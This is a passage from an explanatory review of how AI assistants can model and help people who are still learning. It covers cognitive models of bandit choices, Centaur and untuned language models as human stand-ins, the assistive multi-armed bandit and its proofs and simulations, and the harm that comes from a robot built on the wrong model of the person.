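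One test used 386 people who each made 90 choices among three options, with the best option changing every 15 rounds. The programs had an average Bayesian information criterion of 70.6, compared with 76.1 for a standard learning model (lower is better). Starting the search from the standard model instead of an empty template gave a worse average of 74.5, although an expert's starting point did help in the study's planning task.

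Program search can also describe people's mistakes in harder problems. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) made small edits to programs that solve abstract grid puzzles, and reproduced about half of the wrong answers people gave. The edited programs were usually simpler than the correct ones, which suggests that people often settle for a rule that is too simple.

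### Language models trained on human choices

The models so far apply to one task at a time. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model, Llama 3.1, on written records of many different experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, takes the instructions and everything that has happened in a session as input and predicts the person's next response. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* describes the training data as more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that Centaur made better predictions than existing cognitive models in 159 of those experiments.

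Some critics question whether Centaur helps us understand the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A designer who only needs predictions could accept that. A more practical worry is that Centaur does not share people's limits. Critics in O'Grady's (2025) report for *Science* point out that it can recall more digits and respond faster than people can. Such a model could be a poor stand-in for someone who needs an AI partner's help because they forget things.

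The most serious objection to using Centaur as an AI partner is that it behaves unlike people when it makes its own choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) first tested it on a bandit in which the better arm paid 80% of the time for 50 rounds and then swapped with the worse one. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than untuned Llama did. But when Centaur played the game, it reversed its preference only weakly. In some runs it kept pulling the originally better arm after the swap, and in others it switched between the arms almost at random. Untuned Llama's own choices looked more like the simulated learner's.

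The second test used the Horizon task and data from 31 people. Centaur predicted their free choices about as well as a delta-rule model did, but its own choices did not differ between short and long games the way people's do. Both tests used kinds of task that Centaur had trained on. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, it predicted people's choices less well than a hand-written model did. The reason Centaur can predict people's choices without behaving like them is probably the same as for the model in Wilson and Collins's example, which merely repeats recent choices.

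Other critics suspect that Centaur mainly extends patterns in people's past choices and makes little use of the task, as *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) argues. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, say that Centaur kept most of its accuracy in earlier studies that removed the instructions or left only the past choices, but that each study covered just four experiments.

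Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data and tested them on about 30 experiments. They kept the past choices and the layout of the text but replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the models' gain from training and lowered their performance to below chance. Oh and Gobet conclude that past choices alone cannot explain the models' performance. This is good evidence that the models use the missing details, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret because the models were never trained on such placeholders. The below-chance score suggests that the altered text steered them toward wrong predictions.

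In the same study, model size mattered mainly when the experiments were unfamiliar. For new people doing experiments from the training set, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. Eight models that they compared closely had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 (average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better). On 18 new experiments, the same eight had losses between 0.788 and 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on the new experiments, although most of the 14 were smaller than that model. For an AI partner in an unfamiliar activity, training on other human experiments may therefore add less than starting from a larger model.

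A language model can also explain its predictions in words. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) let a language model write out its reasoning before predicting choices between gambles, and rewarded it for accurate predictions. It was about as accurate as a model trained the way Centaur was. However, it predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble, not what one person would do after a series of wins and losses.

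### Untuned language models as stand-ins for people

An ordinary language model would be a convenient substitute for a person because it needs no human data. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested whether DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 behave like people in a bandit task. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition, reading a list of its past choices and rewards before each answer.

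When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models resembled people on average but varied much more from game to game than people did from one another. People in an earlier experiment had split their choices 49% to 51%, and DeepSeek's average in one condition was exactly 50% to 50%. But the spread between people was 18 percentage points, while the spread between DeepSeek's games was 45. The largest possible spread around an even split is about 50, which would require choosing a single arm throughout every game. At the least random setting, the three models chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games, and they switched arms after only 3% to 9% of losses.

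When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, this rigidity did little harm. With their output at its least random setting, all three models chose the better arm at least 95% of the time. A designer who looked only at rewards would miss the problem. Making the output more random did not make the models explore like people. At the most random setting, Gemini switched after about half of its losses and earned 50 rewards per game, compared with 74 at the least random.

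Wang and colleagues attribute the rigidity to slow learning combined with a very high inverse temperature. But the inverse temperature was almost always at the upper limit they had set, and the model they fitted had no term for repetition, so a tendency to repeat choices could also explain the rigidity. The three language models also had to answer with a single token (one letter), which left no room for reasoning, and stronger models have since come out.

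Reasoning helps more with drawing conclusions than with exploring. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others half the time. After 2 to 15 tests of their choice, players had to name the odd button. The 46 people who finished the experiment were right about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best language models. A perfect player would average 67.8%.

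Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from testing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. With longer reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its tests less well. Testing earned no reward in this task, so the task measures only information-seeking, not the balance between learning and earning in a bandit. Even so, an AI partner trained with such a model in place of a person would be practising with a model that explores differently from people.

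### Choosing a model for an AI partner

The best choice depends on how much data the designer has and how much the situations the AI puts people in will differ from those in the data.

| Model | Data needed | Accuracy on familiar tasks | Can a designer read it? | Outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | A few hundred choices per person | 60.6% in the four-armed bandit | Yes | Gives clear predictions, which may be wrong |
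| Large network | Choices from hundreds of people, but no separate fit for a new person | 68.3% in the same task | Barely, though hybrid versions are easier | Hard to anticipate |
| Tiny network | 500 to 3,000 choices per person, or about 350 with a teacher | Often as good as a larger network | With some work | Hard to anticipate, but possible to plot |
| Program found by search | 90 choices each from 386 people in one study | Up to about a point below a network on human data | Yes, if short | A designer can inspect its assumptions |
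| Fine-tuned language model | Millions of choices, but no separate fit for a new person | Usually better than hand-written models | No | Much less accurate on new experiments |
| Untuned language model | None | Rigid, unlike people, in simple bandits | No | Depends on the model and the prompt |

The last column is especially important because an AI partner creates new situations. In the four-armed data, people always chose the arm they pulled. Suppose instead that someone asks for layout C and the robot sets up A. The delta rule can treat the reward from A like any other, but a habit model needs a further assumption because the person asked for C and experienced A. The same problem affects the programs in which one different choice erases the urge to repeat, since the data can't show whether the urge also disappears when someone else makes that choice. A network would also return a prediction,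 but its designer would have little way of telling which assumption the prediction relied on.

To settle this, the designer needs some rounds in which the computer picks the arm, as in the first four rounds of the Horizon task, followed by free choices that show what the person learned. More data from people choosing alone would not be enough. Until such data exist, a short program or hand-written rule is the safer basis for planning the AI's actions, because the designer can see and change its assumptions about an override. A network trained on the same people is still useful for checking how much that simpler model misses.

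## Computing the best help for a person who is still learning

A designer who has a rule for how someone learns must still work out what the AI should do with it. Chan and colleagues modelled this problem as a game, the assistive multi-armed bandit, and used it to study when help is possible and which kinds of learner are easiest to help.

### One round of the game

In an assistive bandit, the person suggests arms and the robot pulls them. Each round has three steps:

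1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms the robot has pulled so far and the rewards that followed.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, either the suggested one or another.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave. The robot does not see the reward.

At the desk, someone might ask for layout A, find that the robot has set up C, and learn over the day what C is like to work at. The team's regret depends only on the arms the robot pulls. In the basic version, the robot knows the rule the person follows but not the arms' payout rates. The person applies their rule to whatever the robot pulls, and doesn't try to steer the robot or guess its plans.

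A robot that copies every suggestion does exactly as well as the person would alone. A robot with a good model of the person can do better, even though everything it learns about the rewards comes from the person, because people do not always make good use of what they know. They may give up on a good arm after one bad result, or miss the best arm through carelessness, and the robot can correct for both.

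### Someone who already knows the best arm

Suppose the person is noisily optimal and makes each suggestion independently of the others. The robot can then count the suggestions and pull whichever arm is ahead. If the person suggests the best arm with probability f* and arm i with probability fᵢ, the team's expected regret never exceeds

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the worse arms,

however many rounds they play. The reason is that a worse arm is unlikely to stay ahead for long. After t rounds, the probability that arm i has at least as many suggestions as the best arm is at most exp(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²). These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all rounds is finite, and so is the expected number of mistaken pulls.

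If two arms' average rewards differ by 0.2 and a person suggests the better one 60% of the time, the chance that the worse arm has at least as many suggestions as the better one is at most 36% after 50 rounds and 2% after 200. The expected number of mistaken pulls is at most 49.5, and each loses 0.2 on average, so the expected total loss is at most about 9.9. An exact calculation gives about 2.4 if the robot breaks ties at random, so the bound is loose. Without the robot, the person would lose an average of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per round, or 80 over a thousand rounds.

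In an ordinary bandit, even the best learner's regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Helping a person who already knows the best arm is therefore easier than finding that arm from scratch, but helping a person who is still learning is at least as hard, because their suggestions can't contain more information about the arms than the rewards they saw.

### Someone who is still learning

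Chan and colleagues show that a robot can also help a "noisily greedy" learner, who suggests the arm with the highest average reward to date more often than any other arm. The robot sets aside some rounds for exploration, which become rarer over time but never stop. With two arms, for example, it could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between them regardless of what the person suggests. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often.

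By round 100, this robot has spent 10% of its rounds exploring, and by round 10,000 only 1%. But each arm still gets an unlimited number of pulls in the long run, so the person's averages approach the true payout rates and the best arm eventually leads the count. The average loss per round then shrinks to zero, a property called consistency. Consistency is weaker than finite regret because the total loss can keep growing. This result assumes the person learns as much from an arm they didn't ask for as from one they did.

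If the robot only counts suggestions and never explores, the team can get stuck on the worse arm forever. Suppose the person knows that one arm is worth 0.5 but has never tried the other, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The person is greedy, but curious enough to suggest the unknown arm first.

The robot pulls the unknown arm in round 1, and with probability 0.3 it gives no reward. The person's average for that arm is then 0, so they suggest the known arm in round 2. Each arm now has one suggestion, and the robot breaks the tie in favour of the latest, so it pulls the known arm. The person learns nothing new about the unknown arm, so they keep suggesting the known one, which leads the count from round 3 on. The team loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in every round from round 2 on.

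Because this happens with probability 0.3, the expected loss is at least 0.06 per round, however long the game lasts. It can be higher, since the team can also get stuck after a good start followed by several losses. A greedy person playing alone has the same problem, because they would abandon the unknown arm as soon as its average fell below 0.5. This happens at some point with probability 3/7, so they would lose about 0.086 per round on average. The robot therefore does not cause the problem, but its method, which works well for someone who knows the best arm, does not fix it.

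In a single round, a random slip by a knowledgeable person looks the same as a learner's mistake. Random slips cancel out as the robot counts more suggestions, but a learner's mistake leads to more suggestions of the same arm, which makes the mistake look like a firm preference. A few scheduled pulls of the unknown arm would break this cycle by giving the person new evidence.

### Why a poor strategy can be easy to help

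Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone playing alone. If one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 50%, a person following it chooses the worse arm in 37.5% of rounds and averages 0.075 less reward per round than if they always chose the better arm. They don't improve with more play. Yet Chan and colleagues prove that, when rewards are either 1 or 0, a robot helping such a person can do as well as the best possible player of an ordinary bandit.

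This works because the person's suggestion, together with the last arm the robot pulled, reveals the last reward. If the person suggests the arm that the robot has just pulled, it paid. If they suggest any other arm, it didn't. The following rounds show how this works:

| Round | Person suggests | Robot pulls | Reward, hidden from the robot | What the next suggestion reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
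| 1 | A | A | 0 | The person suggests C, so A paid 0 |
| 2 | C | B | 1 | The person suggests B, so B paid 1 |
| 3 | B | D | 0 | The person suggests A, so D paid 0 |

The robot therefore knows every past reward before its next pull. It does not have to follow the person's suggestions, and can run the optimal bandit policy as if it saw the rewards itself. A person who suggested arm 1 after every win and arm 0 after every loss would be just as easy to help, although that would be a senseless way to play alone.

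People don't always follow win-stay-lose-shift, but a robot can allow for their slips if it knows how often they happen. Suppose the person follows the rule 90% of the time. If an arm gives a reward with probability p, they stay on it with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, so a difference of 0.2 between two arms' reward probabilities becomes a difference of 0.16 in how often the person stays. Compared with a person who never slips, the robot needs roughly 1.6 times as many pulls to be equally sure which arm is better. This case may be common, since win-stay-lose-shift best described about half of the people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

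A general limit lies behind this result. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If four arms are equally likely to be best, finding out which one it is takes two bits. Chan and colleagues show that if the robot pulls a worse arm in round t with probability at most f(t), the person's suggestions up to then must contain at least

(1 − f(t)) log₂N − 1

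bits about which of the N arms is best. To be right 90% of the time, the robot needs at least 0.8 bits with four arms and 2.6 bits with sixteen. With two arms the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't limit anything.

The person's suggestions can't contain this information unless the person has seen enough rewards to have it. For its regret to grow only logarithmically, the robot must therefore make sure the person samples every arm often enough. Always pulling the arm it currently estimates to be best does not ensure this.

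### What choices reveal about rewards

For most learners, each suggestion reveals much less than it does under win-stay-lose-shift. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied an observer who tries to estimate the arms' average rewards from a good learner's choices alone. They proved that the observer's accuracy depends on how much the learner explores. If the learner pulls an arm n times on average, the observer's expected error for that arm is at least 1/(16√n), for n ≥ 1.

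The number of times the best learners pull bad arms grows only with the logarithm of the game's length. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 therefore only doubles that number, which lowers the minimum error by 29%. This slow improvement is acceptable to an observer who only needs to identify the best arm, because the learner ends up choosing it. It matters more to a robot that has to decide whether to try a neglected arm again.

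Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, set a different goal, which was to recover what the learner currently believes about the arms, right or wrong. They studied learners who choose arm a with probability

qₐ = Φ((μₐ − κ)/σₐ),

where μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation of the learner's belief about the arm, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is close to Thompson sampling. An observer who knows the learner's starting uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are can calculate σₐ from the pulls alone. If it also knows the choice probabilities, it can reverse the formula and find how much better the learner thinks one arm is than another.

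The calculation becomes unreliable as the learner settles on one arm. Suppose there are two arms and both standard deviations are 0.1. A learner who picks one arm 80% of the time believes it is better by 0.168. The believed difference is 0.465 at 99% and 0.618 at 99.9%, so an error of 0.9 percentage points in the choice probability changes the answer by 0.153. Near an even split, the same error changes it by only 0.0045.

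Petriconi and colleagues therefore leave out rounds in which the learner has nearly made up their mind. Getting the probabilities at all is a harder problem for a robot helping a person, because the person makes each choice only once. The robot would have to estimate them from a fitted model or from many similar moments.

Recommender systems face a similar problem, because people rarely tell a video or restaurant app how much they enjoyed something. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who can only accept or reject each recommendation. The user keeps a confidence interval for each type of item and rejects a recommendation only if its whole interval lies below that of another type. If the user accepts, only the user sees the reward.

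The system learns little from an acceptance here, because the user accepts anything that might still be good. It learns more from a rejection, but an early one may reflect bad luck, since the user has little experience and their intervals are still unreliable. Yao and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm with two stages. In the first, it recommends one type repeatedly until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, and continues until the user has accepted enough items to judge well. In the second, it always recommends the remaining type with the fewest acceptances and permanently drops any type the user rejects. The last type left is the system's answer.

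The first stage takes (2K/δ)^(1/α)/ρ acceptances, where K is the number of types, δ is the allowed chance of error in the second stage, α is how willing the user is to explore, and ρ is a minimum level for another part of the user's confidence. With ten types and α and ρ both at 1, the system needs 400 acceptances for a 5% chance of error and 2,000 for 1%. If the system could see the rewards, going from 5% to 1% would take only about 1.5 times as many rounds. Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the faster growth that comes from not seeing them. If α is 2, the system needs only 20 acceptances for a 5% chance of error, but the second stage takes longer because such a user is slower to reject anything.

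A person's preferences are not always harder to infer when the person is still learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the outcome is switched. An observer sees which button the person presses and which fruit comes out, and wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

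If ε is 0.5, the buttons make no difference. Someone who knows this presses them at random, so the observer learns nothing from the presses. A learner who doesn't know it and gets an apple from the first button tends to press it again if they like apples, and to try the other if they prefer bananas. The observer can infer the learner's taste from these choices, even though they don't help the learner get the fruit they prefer.

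Giles and Chan found the same effect in simulations of a five-by-five grid with two rewarding squares whose values the observer had to infer. The observer could infer more from learners than from people who already knew the task when the simulated people chose noisily (an inverse temperature of 2), but inferred less from learners when they chose more consistently (an inverse temperature of 10). In both cases, the observer knew exactly how the simulated person learned.

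### Computing the robot's policy

The proofs describe robots for particular kinds of people. To find good help for any given learning rule, the designer has to solve the partially observable Markov decision process introduced earlier, in which both the payout rates and the person's beliefs are hidden. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls that solving it was the hard part of the project, because standard solvers track a probability for every possible hidden state.

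Chan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network instead of tracking these probabilities explicitly. In each round, the network takes in the last arm the robot pulled and the person's new suggestion, and returns a probability for each arm.

The researchers trained it on simulated people in four steps:

1. Draw a payout rate for each arm at random.
2. Simulate a whole game between the current robot and a person who follows the chosen learning rule.
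3. Repeat this for thousands of games.
4. Change the network's weights so that pulls followed by more reward than expected become more likely, and pulls followed by less become less likely.

The last step is a policy-gradient update, which in its basic form is

w ← w + η Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | what the robot had seen),

where w stands for the network's weights, η is the size of the step, π is the robot's policy, and Gₜ is how much more reward followed the pull in round t than expected. The team used a version called proximal policy optimization, which keeps any one update from changing the policy too much. Each update used 5,000 games of 50 rounds, and 100 updates made 500,000 games for each learning rule.

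The researchers can use the simulation's rewards to calculate Gₜ. The network never receives these rewards, so the finished robot can work with someone whose rewards are hidden. However, this method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. Chan later wrote that he had run a standard solver for hours and confirmed that the trained policies were optimal in some of the environments.

### Results with simulated people

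The main experiment had four arms, 50 rounds and payout rates drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues simulated six people, five who were learners and one who already knew the best arm. They trained a separate robot for each person and measured average results over 100,000 games.

In a separate test, the researchers asked how much the first five choices of an unassisted person reveal about the payout rates. They calculated the factor by which observing those choices changed the plausibility of the true rates. A factor of 1 means the choices revealed nothing. The factors in the table are geometric averages, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

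| Simulated person | Plausibility of the true payout rates after five choices | Change in total reward with the robot's help |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | × 2.6 | +3.75 |
| UCB-style rule with softmax noise | × 1.03 | +2.43 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | × 1.6 | +2.13 |
| Noisily optimal | × 4.7 | +1.46 |
| Thompson sampling | × 1.02 | +0.60 |
| Gittins index | × 2.6 | −0.71 |

With the robot's help, a simulated person using win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted policy. Help added 3.75 to the reward, so the robot roughly halved the person's regret, from about 7.25. In theory, the assisted team should match the best unassisted policy exactly. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training.

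A robot that simply copied the Gittins learner would have changed nothing, but the trained robot lost 0.71, which gives an idea of how large the training error can be. That loss is slightly more than the whole gain for Thompson sampling, so a better-trained robot might help a Thompson sampler noticeably more. Four learners gained, all by a statistically significant amount, though with 100,000 games even a tiny gain would be significant.

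A robot can help more when the person reveals more and has more room to improve. The person using the Gittins index reveals a lot but already plays nearly as well as possible. The person using Thompson sampling also plays fairly well, and their choices are so random that five of them reveal almost nothing. When the researchers added variants of the rules with more or less randomness, regret with help was lower for those whose first five choices revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Making a person's choices less random generally made the person easier to help.

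Chan and colleagues tried two other ways of sharing the work. In one, the person and the robot took turns pulling arms. In the other, the robot moved first in each round and either pulled an arm itself or let the person pull one. Help lowered regret for win-stay-lose-shift, epsilon-greedy and the UCB-style rule in both versions. Win-stay-lose-shift lost some of its advantage because the person's choices now used up pulls instead of only informing the robot.

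The version in which the robot moves first makes its plan easy to see, since it learns about the person only by giving up its own turn. Robots trained with learners tended to go through three phases:

- **Explore:** the robot pulls all the arms about equally, so that the person gets a good idea of each.
- **Observe:** it lets the person choose and watches which arm they prefer.
- **Exploit:** it pulls that arm itself for the rest of the game, which prevents the person's later slips from costing anything.

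The robot can't see the rewards, so it gains no direct information from the first phase. It uses that phase to teach the person, to make their later choices more informative. A robot trained with someone who already knew the best arm skipped this phase. An equivalent robot at the desk would set up each layout for a few days before asking the person which one they want. Chan and colleagues identified this pattern by looking at example games and did not report how often it occurred or how long each phase lasted.

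### A person who avoids risk

The learners described so far judge rewards correctly. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) applies the method to a simulated person who follows a UCB rule but distorts rewards and probabilities as prospect theory describes. Such a person tends to prefer small, reliable gains to larger, uncertain ones. A robot that only learned to predict this person's choices would copy the distortion.

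In this version, unlike the original, the robot sees a label for the kind of reward after each pull, such as "type 3". It doesn't see what that reward is worth to the person, but it is given the exact form of the distortion. In each round, it looks for label values that would explain the person's past choices, given the distortion, and then reverses the distortion to estimate what each reward is worth to the person. It uses these corrected values to choose an arm.

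The study tested the robot in two games and compared it with the person alone and with a UCB player who saw rewards accurately:

| Game | Accurate player | Risk-averse person alone | Person with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risky arm is better | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
| The safe arm is better | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

In the game where taking risks was better, the robot raised the average return by 2.14, closing only about 12% of the gap between the person and the accurate player. This gain was not statistically significant, but the accurate player did score significantly higher than both the person and the team. In the game where the safe arm was better, the person's caution happened to help, and the robot's corrections lowered the average return by 2.23. The team still scored above the accurate player in that game, and the average returns of the person, the team and the accurate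 player differed significantly overall.

Even with perfect knowledge of the distortion, the robot helped little. The study suggests this is partly because the distortion also changes how the person explores, which the robot's method does not fully correct. The results also depend on treating caution as an error. If someone dislikes unpredictable outcomes, the average return is the wrong measure of how well the robot helped them, and we can't tell from their choices alone whether their caution is an error or a preference.

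### Guarantees for a person who knows what they want

Theorists have made more progress on assistance games in which the person knows their own preference. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for playing such games repeatedly. In each round, the person sees their current preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. In the assistive bandit, by contrast, the assistant never sees the reward and the person has to discover what they like.

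The paper measures success by assistance regret, the gap between what the pair earned and a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

Regret = α × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward earned).

With ten possible preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies. The algorithms avoid checking every pair by treating the assistant's policy as a menu with one response for each of the person's actions. The person picks the combination of action and response that best suits their preference. Adding a combination to the menu helps less when the menu already contains good ones, and there are efficient ways to get close to the best choice in problems with such diminishing returns.

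Those methods guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. If the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57 per round. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same.

The person and the assistant must also learn without a common planner. They can do this if the person changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. The assistant can adapt quickly by running a separate learning algorithm for each action the person might take. Regret then grows in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing the person's policy changes through a sequence of actions, the rate improves to √T, which is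 the best possible. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100.

These rates describe how losses grow in the long run and don't predict the losses over a few hours of work. The full bound for the slower rate also includes factors that depend on the number of actions. With five actions each, the bound taken literally exceeds the largest possible total reward until the pair have played well over 100 billion rounds.

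The guarantees also depend on the person following prescribed behaviour, whereas the assistive bandit starts from a description of how people actually behave. Few people would run an optimisation algorithm to decide when to change their habits. The guarantees further require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Treating a learner's view of the options as the "preference" would break this condition, because that view depends on what the assistant has shown them. The paper leaves open how to handle long interactions under one fixed preference, and cases where the assistant also has private information.

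*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how much a knowledgeable person can gain by choosing actions for what they communicate. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, starting with two blocks already stacked. For the first shape, the person's only good move is to put a block beside the stack, while for the second, putting it beside the stack or on top is equally good.

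Suppose the robot starts with a 30% belief in the first shape and assumes that the person acts as if alone. The person puts a block beside the stack. Someone building the first shape would always do this, and someone building the second would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in the first shape rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35) = 46%. The second shape is still more likely under the robot's belief, so the robot builds that. The person could not have prevented this mistake because they had no better move.

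The paper solves this with a robot that assumes the person chooses moves with the robot's reactions in mind. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top, where its purpose is clear, so the robot infers from a block beside the stack that the person wants the first. The paper proves that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single step and gives the best possible joint strategy. It would not help a learner in the same way, because a learner can't signal a goal they haven't discovered yet.

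### Chan's later criticisms

Chan has since been critical of the assistive bandit. He considers its main contributions to be the proof that a robot can fail forever if it ignores the person's learning and, arguably, the use of deep reinforcement learning to find the robot's policy. The paper called the success with win-stay-lose-shift surprising, but it now seems fairly obvious to him. He also worries that bandits may be too simple. The project began with a more general problem that included tasks with states, and he says in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that narrowing it to bandits removed most of what had made it interesting.

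Another criticism is practical: training a network in simulation produces a robot that helps, but it does not show designers how to account for a person's learning in the methods they already use to infer preferences. Chan thinks that almost nobody in AI safety has built on the work, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, developers usually trained a model to predict which outputs people prefer, then trained the AI to produce outputs that the model scored highly. No person acted alongside the AI, and the method made no explicit allowance for people being unsure what they want.

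Chan would now give up most of the other theorems, and much of the space given to simulations, for a simple test on real human data. Without one, the results show only how to help a person who follows a known rule exactly, even after the robot overrides them. Every "person" in the experiments was a short program, and for each result reported here the robot had trained with that same program. Some robots that Chan and colleagues trained with a different program from the one they were tested with left the person worse off than playing alone.

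## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

No real person matches a model exactly, so a designer needs to know how much a mismatch hurts performance. Chan and colleagues measured this first for an observer that only estimates the arms' payout rates, and then for a robot that acts.

### When watching someone makes an estimate worse

An observer inferred the payout rates of four arms from an epsilon-greedy learner's first five choices. When the observer knew the learner's rule, seeing the choices made the true rates 1.6 times as plausible to it, on average. When it assumed instead that the learner was noisily optimal, the true rates became 0.79 times as plausible, so it would have done better to ignore the choices.

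The same wrong assumption gave factors of 0.79 for Thompson sampling and 0.74 for the UCB-style rule. The observer still learned something from people using win-stay-lose-shift and the Gittins index, but the factors fell from 2.6 to 1.1 and 1.2.

A wrong model of the person misleads the observer from the first request. In this experiment, a noisily optimal person asks for the best arm 92.5% of the time and for each of the other three 2.5% of the time. After one request, an observer who assumes the person behaves this way is 92.5% sure that the requested arm is the best. But a learner's first request is a guess, so the observer should still be only 25% sure. If the learner then repeats a lucky guess, the observer becomes even more confident.

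### The cost of the wrong robot

Chan and colleagues then paired each of their six trained robots with each of the six simulated people. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone. Each row is a simulated person, and each column is the kind of person the robot had trained with.

| Person | Win-stay-lose-shift | UCB-style | Epsilon-greedy | Noisily optimal | Thompson | Gittins |
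|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.10 | 0.94 | −1.97 | 0.80 | −2.21 |
| UCB-style | −1.19 | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.51 | 0.74 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −0.60 | −2.20 | 2.13 | −3.95 | −2.18 | −0.11 |
| Noisily optimal | 1.17 | 1.28 | 0.24 | 1.46 | 1.24 | −3.09 |
| Thompson | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 0.60 | −1.53 |
| Gittins | −0.28 | −0.85 | −1.09 | −1.50 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

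A robot that copied every suggestion would score 0 in every row. In theory, the robot that trained with a given person should score highest in that person's row. In the rows for Thompson sampling, the UCB-style rule and the Gittins index, another robot beats it by 0.06 to 0.43, so differences of a few tenths may come from imperfect training.

The largest losses are much bigger than that. The robot built for a noisily optimal person lowers an epsilon-greedy learner's score by 3.95, nearly twice as much as a robot built for that learner would have raised it. A robot built for the wrong kind of learner usually does better, scoring higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairings. Assuming noisy optimality was also worse than giving no help in almost every case when the person and robot took turns, or when the robot chose whether to let the person act.

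A designer may have to install one robot without knowing which rule the person follows. The next table covers the four learners that the right robot could help: epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and the UCB-style rule.

| Robot trained for | Average gain | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.66 | −1.19 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.43 | −2.18 |
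| UCB-style rule | 0.19 | −2.20 |
| Gittins index | −0.78 | −2.21 |
| Noisily optimal | −1.21 | −3.95 |

The robot trained for epsilon-greedy has the best average and is the only one that never does harm. But these averages treat the four learners as equally common. If more than 39% of people used win-stay-lose-shift and the other three rules were equally common, the robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift would have the higher average. Steyvers and colleagues found that about half of people used win-stay-lose-shift. At that share, the averages would be 1.69 for the win-stay-lose-shift robot and 1.17 for the epsilon-greedy one. A designer who cared only about the average would then choose the win-stay-lose-shift robot, which could make some people worse off.

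Adding people who need less help also changes the comparison. If all six simulated people are equally common, the epsilon-greedy robot averages 0.72 and the win-stay-lose-shift robot averages 0.59. The epsilon-greedy robot's worst result is then −1.09, when paired with the Gittins player.

The experiment is good evidence that a wrong model can make a robot's help harmful, even in a short game with simple players. It doesn't show which robot a designer should give to people. Even when win-stay-lose-shift fits a person better than a few other rules, the person still departs from it, and their fitted parameters may not hold in a later session. People may also react to being overridden in ways that none of the six programs does.

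### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

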